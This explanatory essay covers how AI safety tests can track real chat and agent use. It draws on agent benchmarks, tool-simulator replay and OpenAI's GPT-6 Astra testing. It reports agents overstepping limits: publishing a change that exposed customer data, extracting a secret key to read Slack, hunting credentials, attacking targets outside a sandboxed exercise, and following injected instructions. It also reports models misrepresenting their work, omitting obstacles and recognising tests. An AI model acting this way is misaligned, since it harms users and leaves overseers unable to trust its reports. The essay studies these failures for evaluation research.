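Early safety benchmarks for agents, such as AgentHarm (2024), mostly gave models openly harmful requests and simulated tools. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo et al., 2026) found that models that seemed safe on AgentHarm still failed often in everyday tasks that someone had tampered with. In one, an agent had information about the user's allergy but relied on a falsified product description and ordered food containing the allergen.

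*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most thorough tests of coding agents so far. It has 212 software tasks, each with a danger that the agent will come across while working. For example, a package that the agent installs might secretly send passwords to an outsider. The agent's record would show only an ordinary, successful installation, so the benchmark checks the logs of the server that would receive the passwords.

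An agent can also avoid harm by failing to do the job. To rule this out, every task has a harmless version that needs the same skills. The agent attempts each version four times, and a task counts towards its safety score only if the agent completes the harmless version every time. The agent fails the task if it causes harm in any attempt at the dangerous version.

Feng and colleagues tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five harnesses. The table shows three pairs that were equally good at the harmless versions.

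| Model and harness | Harmless tasks completed | Dangerous tasks with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 92.0% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 92.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max in Codex | 97.2% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 97.2% | 63.6% |
| GLM-5.3 in Mini-SWE-agent | 96.2% | 28.4% |
| GLM-5.3 in Codex | 96.2% | 77.0% |

Safety evidently depends on more than skill, and for some models the harness matters as much as the choice of model. Codex's standing instructions tell the agent to keep going until it has solved the problem. Mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler harness, has no such instruction. Feng and colleagues think instructions like Codex's can override a model's decision to stop. This is plausible for GLM-5.3, but Qwen3.8-Max caused harm less often in Codex than in Claude Code, so the instructions can't fully explain the differences between harnesses.

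Opus 4.8 failed 20.9% of tasks, but a task counts as failed if even one of its four attempts causes harm, so the share of harmful attempts could be anywhere from about 5% to 21%. Every task also contained a trap, which most real tasks don't. The researchers turned off permission checks in Claude Code and approvals in Codex, so nobody could step in. The results are better for comparing agents than for estimating how often they will harm users.

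Some of the failures would be hard to predict from chat because the model recognized the danger. In one run, a user asked Kimi K3, working in Codex, to let people download a company's support files without logging in. The model noted that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out asking, so it made the change and published it. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped.

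In another task, an agent suspected that a program was malicious and ran it on copies of the user's files. The program still wrote ten junk files into the real folder, because copying the files didn't limit where it could write. A chat test could show that a model knows not to trust an unfamiliar program, but not whether it can inspect one safely.

Ten of the 11 models also did worse when the danger was in a file, a web search result or a program's output than when it was in the user's request. This is a particular problem for old chat tests, because they nearly always put the danger in what the user types. Newer models are narrowing the gap. On tasks that both could do, Opus 4.8's failure rate was 40 percentage points lower than Opus 4.6's when the danger was outside the request, and 21 points lower when it was in the request.

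Even tests of coding agents sometimes give conflicting results. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm on somewhat fewer tasks than GPT-5.5 in all four harnesses they tried, but OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often. The tests measure different faults, so both results could be right, but either one alone would give a misleading picture of whether the newer model was safer.

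Developers now report chat and agent safety separately. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model did about as well as Opus 4.8 on harmful chat requests but resisted prompt injection better in coding, computer use and browsing, so a chat test would have missed most of the improvement. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take misaligned or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work.

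### The case for old chat prompts

The best evidence in favour of chat tests comes from Sheahan and Carroll. They had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag responses containing anything it judged misaligned, without giving it a list of faults to look for. They compared the resulting ranking of the models with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging long, artificial scenarios that test for deception, resistance to oversight and other high-stakes behaviour.

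For the 11 models that appeared in both, the rank correlation was 0.973. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising, given how old and short the WildChat conversations are.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the rankings and don't choose between them. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also holds when the stakes are high, in which case old chat prompts would be more valuable than they look. Or Petri's overall scores may depend heavily on common faults, such as inventing facts, complying too readily or refusing the wrong requests. Both methods would then be measuring everyday quality, and we would learn little from either ranking about rare, serious failures.

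Release date may also explain part of the agreement, since both methods show similar trends as newer models come out. If most new models are better at nearly everything, two tests with little else in common will still rank the models similarly. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a better check, but 11 models are too few to do this well.

The judge's preferences are also unlikely to have produced the result. An OpenAI model might favour other OpenAI models, but the order of the 15 models hardly changed when Sheahan and Carroll used the older o3 as the judge instead.

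A good ranking of models still falls well short of predicting what agents will do. It doesn't show how often each model fails, and the agreement was much weaker when Sheahan and Carroll looked at individual faults within OpenAI's own models. Petri's scenarios also differ from ordinary coding work. And a chat ranking gives each model one position, though a model's position in agent work can change with the harness. GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28% of tasks in one harness, about as good a result as Opus 4.8's, and on 77% in another, where it did worse than GPT-5.5.

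## How can safety tests keep up with what people do?

The simplest way to update an old test is to replace its prompts with recent ones. Developers can do this fairly easily for chat because they already have the conversations. Agent sessions are harder to reuse because they depend on files and services that may have since changed. Developers have no user data to reuse for a product that doesn't exist yet.

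### How recent should the prompts be?

A developer that refreshes its prompts has to choose a sampling window, the period from which it draws conversations. A short, recent window best matches what people ask for now, while a long one covers more kinds of use, including seasonal ones.

Suppose agent work grows by one percentage point of traffic a week and reaches 40% on the day of a release, and the developer stops sampling prompts two weeks earlier. On release day, prompts from a two-week window are three weeks old on average, so 37% involve agent work. Prompts from a 12-week window are eight weeks old on average, so 32% do. At the failure rates from the earlier example (2 per 100,000 chat requests and 40 per 100,000 agent requests), the true overall rate is 17.2 per 100,000. The short window gives an estimate of 16.1 and the long one 14.2, while the outdated test gave 3.9. When use changes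 gradually, whether the developer refreshes the prompts matters much more than the exact length of the window.

A developer could also draw most of its test prompts from the past few weeks and some from the same season a year earlier. Williams and colleagues point out that privacy changes can affect which conversations a developer may reuse, so two samples could differ even if users hadn't changed.

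The way testers pick prompts can also bias a comparison between models. Suppose two models each fail on 2% of requests, but on different ones. If testers give both models only the requests that the older one failed, the older model will look much worse, although both fail equally often overall. In its GPT-6 Astra report, OpenAI says it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse than Astra on a set of attacks, because attacker models had designed the prompts to beat earlier models. A random sample of recent traffic doesn't have this bias.

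### Keeping results comparable

New prompts make it hard to compare results over time. Suppose a model fails 3% of a test in January, and its successor fails 4% of a refreshed test in July. The new model could be worse, or the new prompts could be harder.

Running the old model on the new prompts separates the two explanations. If it fails 6% of them, then:

new model on new prompts / old model on old prompts = (new model / old model, both on new prompts) × (new prompts / old prompts, both with the old model)

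Here, 4/3 = (4/6) × (6/3). The new model fails a third less often on the same requests, but the requests have become twice as hard, so users see a third more failures.

OpenAI reruns earlier models for this reason, and warns that scores from different reports generally aren't comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. When it updated some of its alignment tests in September 2026, it added Astra's results on the new versions. Rerunning a model works only while someone can still run the old model unchanged. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores may come from later versions of a model than the one it first released.

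A sensible compromise is to keep part of the test fixed and refresh the rest. A developer with 10,000 prompts could keep 5,000 fixed and draw the other 5,000 at random from recent traffic for each release, then run both the old and new models on all of them. The fixed prompts would show whether the new model had got worse at something the old one could do, and the recent prompts would give an estimate of how often users will see a failure.

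Splitting the test reduces precision only slightly for common faults. At a failure rate of 4%, using 5,000 refreshed prompts instead of 10,000 widens the margin of error from about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. The loss is greater for rare faults, because a test that finds no failures can rule out rates above 0.03% with 10,000 prompts but only rates above 0.06% with 5,000.

The core also becomes less useful as models improve. HealthBench, a public test of health answers, is now more than a year old. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.6, 95.5 and 95.5 on its Consensus version, so a developer that kept only that test would have seen no progress. On the newer HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' work, the same models scored 51.8, 60.5 and 64.7.

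Testers therefore need to replace some of the core from time to time, running the old and new versions side by side once when they do. They should probably keep a few of the easy prompts, since a later model could start failing them again. OpenAI does something like this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It retries the ones that worked in earlier rounds and has automated attackers search for new ones.

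Training on similar prompts can also inflate the score on a fixed core. OpenAI guarded against this by taking half of its fixed set of attacks from an attacker model that it hadn't used to generate training data.

### Replaying an agent's work

Replaying a chat requires only a new response, but an agent's response can include dozens of tool calls. Suppose a developer wants to replay the theatre manager's request to stop selling tickets for shows that have already started. If the new model's commands reach the real website, the test could cause the harm it is meant to forecast. If the commands return no results, the model can't get past the first step.

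Williams and colleagues used another language model as a tool simulator, which reads each command and writes the response the real tool would probably have given. They tried it on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees and gave it four aids. The last column applies these aids to the theatre example.

| Aid | What the simulator gets | How it could help in the theatre's session |
|---|---|---|
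| Original context | The recorded session, with its tool responses | Returns the same time-zone error if the new model runs the same test |
| Matching codebase | The project's files as they were at the time, in an isolated container | Runs the tests on the new model's own edits |
| Past tool responses | A searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other sessions | Shows what a website host normally returns after an upload |
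| Read-only access | Network services that the simulator can consult but not change | Looks up the current ticket listings without altering them |

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. Each aid they tested helped by itself, and the benefits seemed to add up.

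A simulated response can look real and still be wrong. If a simulated upload succeeds when the real server would have refused it, the test can't show whether the new model would work around the refusal. According to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a simulator whose tools never fail would make a model look safer than it is.

A better check is to compare the simulation's failure rates with those in real use. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates were similar. That is encouraging, but this was probably the easiest case, because a model that repeats its own work will issue many of the same commands, and the simulator can copy the recorded responses. If a new model does something its predecessor never tried, such as using a password it found in a file, the simulator has much less to copy. New kinds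 of misbehaviour are especially likely to involve such steps.

For GPT-6 Astra, a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol picked the simulated ending 42.6% of the time. The drop from 49.5% could mean that the simulation was less realistic or that the judge was better.

This kind of replay also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI ran its 54,218 Codex tasks with both Astra and Sol. Anthropic found an average of ten actions per turn in Claude Code. If the Codex turns took as many, the simulator had to produce more than a million tool responses. OpenAI could replay only tasks whose files it could restore, which may leave out work that depends heavily on outside services.

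Outside testers simulate tools too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation, and the institute doesn't yet know how much noticing them affected its behavior.

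The difference between 12% and 0.4% shows how much a forecast can depend on the user's instructions. To estimate how often Astra would overstep in real work, testers would need to know how often people explicitly tell an agent what it may not do. The categories in usage studies don't show this.

### Oversampling the risky cases

Random samples are inefficient for finding rare failures, even when the prompts are current. Testers can instead take more prompts from the kinds of conversation where they expect trouble, then correct for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of their method.

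Suppose an automatic filter flags 1% of conversations as risky. The testers replay 10,000 flagged conversations and 10,000 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 1% | 99% |
| Conversations tested | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures found | 10 | 0 |
| Failure rate in this group | 0.1% | 0% |
| Adds to the overall rate | 10 per million | 0 |

The corrected estimate is 10 failures per million conversations. Without the correction, 10 failures in 20,000 conversations would give an estimate of 500 per million. If the true rate is 10 per million, a purely random sample of 20,000 would have about an 80% chance of containing no failures.

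The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the filter works. Even with no failures in 10,000 responses from the unflagged group, the failure rate there could be up to about 300 per million, 30 times the estimate for all traffic. A single failure in that group would have raised the overall estimate from 10 to 109 per million. Oversampling therefore helps measure dangers that testers already know how to recognize, but it does little to rule out others.

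Oversampling also can't help with uses that don't exist yet. On September 29, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to its safety report to cover "dots", agents that run all the time. Traffic recorded before then contained no requests to dots for testers to oversample.

For such uses, testers have to invent scenarios. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent with a browsing task can't reach the internet but finds a message board with posts urging it to misbehave, for example by revealing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs, while Astra followed them in none. OpenAI developed this kind of test after its agents communicated with one another and broke into Hugging Face in July.

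Testers who invent scenarios can only cover the situations they think of, and models often recognize these scenarios as tests. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test in 26.8% of runs that tested for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real ChatGPT conversations. When separate copies of GPT-5.2 had to spot the tests, they seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Testers could remove some of these signs by starting from real requests and changing only the part they want to test.

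A developer can also release a model to a small group first and watch what happens. OpenAI first restricted access to Astra within the company, then let more employees use it as a coding agent. It now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers. This approach can reveal uses that nobody imagined, but only after they have started.

### What would outside researchers need?

The remedies that use recent traffic are mainly open to the companies that have it. In June 2026, Sheahan and Carroll called for public datasets of agent work, with long sessions, tool use, and tasks that continue from one session to the next. Users would have to consent, and developers would check forecasts made from the data against their own private traffic. A developer could then publish the size of the errors without releasing any private conversations, as OpenAI did with WildChat.

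Such a dataset would also let outsiders compare models from several companies on the same realistic work. AI companies can't easily make this comparison because they can't share their users' private conversations with one another.

The main objection is privacy, which is a more serious problem for agents than for chat. WildChat's users could agree to share what they had typed. A session with an agent may also contain an employer's code, passwords and emails from customers, and the user has no right to consent for the employer or the customers. Removing the private details could stop the software from running. It could also prevent testers from studying how the model handles private information, such as whether it notices patients' names in a spreadsheet before sending it to someone.

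This is a strong argument against publishing raw sessions from companies, but researchers could build a dataset in other ways. They could pay volunteers to do their usual kinds of work in a prepared workspace with invented customers, or collect sessions on open-source software, where the code is already public. Neither would match real use exactly, since volunteers may be more careful and open-source projects probably involve few private records, such as payroll. A developer with private traffic could measure how much these differences affect a forecast.

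A public dataset would also go out of date, and developers could train on it, deliberately or not. Its maintainers would need to add new sessions regularly and keep some unpublished. Alternatively, outsiders could design tests for a developer to run on its private traffic, as in Anthropic's pilot with three research groups. This approach protects users better but still relies on the developer's own systems.

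### What OpenAI tests now

OpenAI, the largest provider of consumer chat, has moved its safety tests well beyond chat prompts, as its report on GPT-6 Astra shows. These are some of the main tests in the report.

| What OpenAI tests | Where the prompts come from | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | Real conversations that earlier models handled badly | Chat |
| Harmful requests to agents | Difficult examples from real traffic | Agents, and chats with connected plugins |
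| Factual errors | ChatGPT conversations that users flagged as wrong | Chat |
| Mental health and self-harm | Long conversations with simulated users | Chat |
| Harmful side effects | Invented tasks in email, browsing, sales and other workplace software | Office agents |
| Response to a blocked action | Invented tasks that begin just after a refusal or warning | Office agents |
| Misaligned behaviour in Codex | 54,218 recorded employee tasks | Coding agents |

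Only the Codex replay uses real tasks that OpenAI didn't select for being difficult. In it, Astra had 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol had 73, a difference too large to be due to chance. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Without asking, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra improved on Sol overall but was worse in at least one respect, as it was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

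OpenAI describes the replay as better evidence about risk inside the company than about outside customers, who use Codex differently.

The workplace tests show why models should be tested with the settings that users get. By default, OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to ask for confirmation. Without the policy, Sol caused harmful side effects in 18.8% of runs and Astra in 3.4%. With it, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. The improvement from Sol to Astra was therefore more than fivefold without the policy but less than threefold with it, which is how people normally use the agents.

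It is harder to tell how well the tests based on real traffic match current use. OpenAI doesn't give the dates of the difficult conversations or the share that came from each product. For the Codex replay, it doesn't say what fraction of employees' tasks had files it could restore. Readers therefore can't reweight the results with newer usage figures.

For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI also published results from representative ChatGPT conversations. The Astra report's chapters on model safety and alignment have no equivalent for ChatGPT, although far more people use ChatGPT than Codex.

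OpenAI also knows about some gaps. It had seen agents in Codex contact other agents working for the same user, but it says none of the measurements in the Astra report cover this.

The tests have kept changing since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, lists a test called "Blocker Deception" where the September report had "Coding Deception". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, also uses the new name. In September, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra did. Continuing that comparison requires results for the same model on both versions of the test.

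In his review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog thezvi, reports that the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. He argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges to become harder. GPT-6.2 Astra did show more signs of recognizing tests, which makes its scores harder to interpret. But equal scores can't show whether it behaves better or worse than GPT-6 Astra in current use. To find out, OpenAI would have to run both models on the same recent requests.
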